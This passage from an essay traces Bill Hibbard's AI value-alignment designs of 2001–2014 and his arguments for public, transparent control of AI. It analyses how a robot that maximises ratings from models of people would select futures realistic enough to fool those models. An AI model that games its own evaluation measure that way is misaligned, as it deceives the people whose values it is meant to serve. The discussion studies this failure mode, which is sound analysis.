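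The more serious difficulty is that the robot searches for high ratings. In 2006 Hibbard relied on recognition more accurate than a human's, but high average accuracy may not be enough. Suppose model Ann misjudges only one future in a million, giving each of those worthless futures a perfect 1. A robot that picked a future at random would almost never pick one of them, but this robot chooses the future with the highest rating. If it compares ten million futures, about ten will be worthless ones rated 1, and if the best correctly rated future is rated 0.9, the robot will choose one of the ten.

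So the objection still applies. The revised design deals with crude fakes, which model Ann would notice, but not with fakes good enough to deceive her, and the robot's search would tend to find those.

### The three versions compared

| | 2001 | 2008 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of value | Happiness shown in faces, voices and body language | Expressions of long-term life satisfaction | Ratings of possible futures, from models of people as they are now |
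| Recognition of humans | Learned once, then hard-wired | Relearned continually, by agreement with the human consensus | Designers list the people at the start; those on the list can admit others |
| Weighting | Effort goes where it is needed, as with a mother's children; no formula | Unhappiness counts for more; no formula | Equal votes, after a function that gives more credit for raising low ratings |
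| Death | A warning that maximizing average happiness could reward the deaths of unhappy people | The dead count as maximally unhappy | The dead count as 0, the lowest rating |
| Time horizon | Predicted future happiness counts; no discount rate | Discount rate strongly favors the long term | Discount rate close to 1 |
| Learning | Simple machines learn to recognize happiness; complex ones learn to produce it | One mind learns values, model and behavior while it acts | One agent learns a model without acting; another then acts and keeps relearning |
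| Politics | Regulation, not a ban | Regulated development, won by a popular movement | Public access to the design and management of AI |

Hibbard changed the source of value most and barely changed the treatment of death after 2004. He kept his wish to favor the unhappy throughout, but did not turn the comparison with a mother into a formula until 2012.

Hibbard widened the group that the machine serves, then narrowed it. In 2001 it was all humans, including any who had moved their minds into machines. Hibbard added that people must accept responsibility for the machines' own happiness. The 2008 bargain covered all other intelligent minds, but the 2014 list starts with only humans.

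Hibbard also kept his distrust of rules that somebody has to interpret. In 2014 he added that human judges could never keep up with the number of possible futures a machine has to evaluate.

### Public control of AI

In the note of error, Hibbard wrote that the 2001 column was mainly about the political problem of safe AI, with only an informal description of a technical solution. That account is generous, since the column contains fairly little about regulation, but it fits much of what he wrote afterwards.

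The computer scientist Bill Joy had called for a ban on intelligent machines. In the 2001 column, Hibbard replied that voters would never give up the prospect of wealth without work. He thought they would accept a rule that the machines must love all humans, much as they accept safety rules for cars and household chemicals. In 2008 Hibbard again looked for a middle path, between a ban and letting everybody experiment freely. But he did want a ban on weapons more intelligent than humans, similar to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, because such weapons could let a small group rule without needing citizens as soldiers.

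By 2014 Hibbard ranked the dangers explicitly, writing in the book that "the greatest risks of AI are political rather than technical." He expected researchers to solve the technical problems. But AI used in competition helps one group win at another's expense, and he thought financial traders caught up in competing would give little thought to the ethics of their systems. Later, people would use wealth to buy greater intelligence, then use that intelligence to gain more wealth. People with ordinary minds would lose, without the heroic struggle shown in films.

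One of his own equations shows how little the technical safeguards help with this. The owners of a private system could replace equal votes with a weight $c(d)$ for each person $d$:

$$u = \sum_{d \in D} c(d)\, u_d \qquad \text{where } \sum_{d \in D} c(d) = 1$$

In the earlier example, Ann rated fish 0.6 and soup 0.4, and Ben rated fish 0 and soup 1. With equal votes, the robot made soup. If Ann owns 90% of the robot and the weights follow ownership, fish scores 0.54 and soup 0.46, so the robot makes fish. In the extreme case, only one owner's values count. The machine would still model the world accurately and have no incentive to change its owner's values, but it could alter everybody else if the owner approved.

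Hibbard considered letting each group have its own system, with a ban on actions that lower any outsider's rating too far. He feared that the systems would compete and that nobody could reliably enforce the ban. A single system for everyone would avoid the competition, but its absolute power over humanity would tempt people to abuse it. He called this "a real dilemma". He also thought companies or nations close to superintelligence might cut corners on ethics to reach it, so the political danger, which he ranked first, would also make technical failures more likely.

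Hibbard admitted that his design was "collectivist and intrusive" and didn't match his political instincts, which he called somewhat libertarian. As a concession to privacy, he suggested letting people opt out of the machine's surveillance. Those who opted out completely would have no direct influence on what the machine did and would depend on the compassion of those who stayed in.

His main remedy was openness. He argued that the people who design and manage advanced AI act on behalf of all humanity, that the law should recognize this, and that the public should be able to see their work. In March 2016 he promoted a petition for transparent AI. According to Hibbard's list, commenters objected that open-source AI would show people with bad or careless intentions how to build dangerous systems. This is a strong objection to publishing how a system works, but a much weaker one to publishing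 what its owners use it for. Hibbard wanted developers to disclose both. In 2019 he called for mandatory standards and said he believed that the many voluntary codes of AI ethics were partly meant as a substitute for them.

A 2018 profile in On Wisconsin, his university's alumni magazine, quotes Hibbard as advocating "public education and control over AI". He thought AI was more likely to cause conflict between groups of humans than between humans and machines, especially if only some people received brain implants. In 2001 he had estimated that human-level AI was about 100 years away, but he now deferred to Kurzweil's date of 2029. When the magazine asked for his ten favorite films about AI, his first choice was one he hoped somebody would make, about political manipulation through a system like Facebook or Google.
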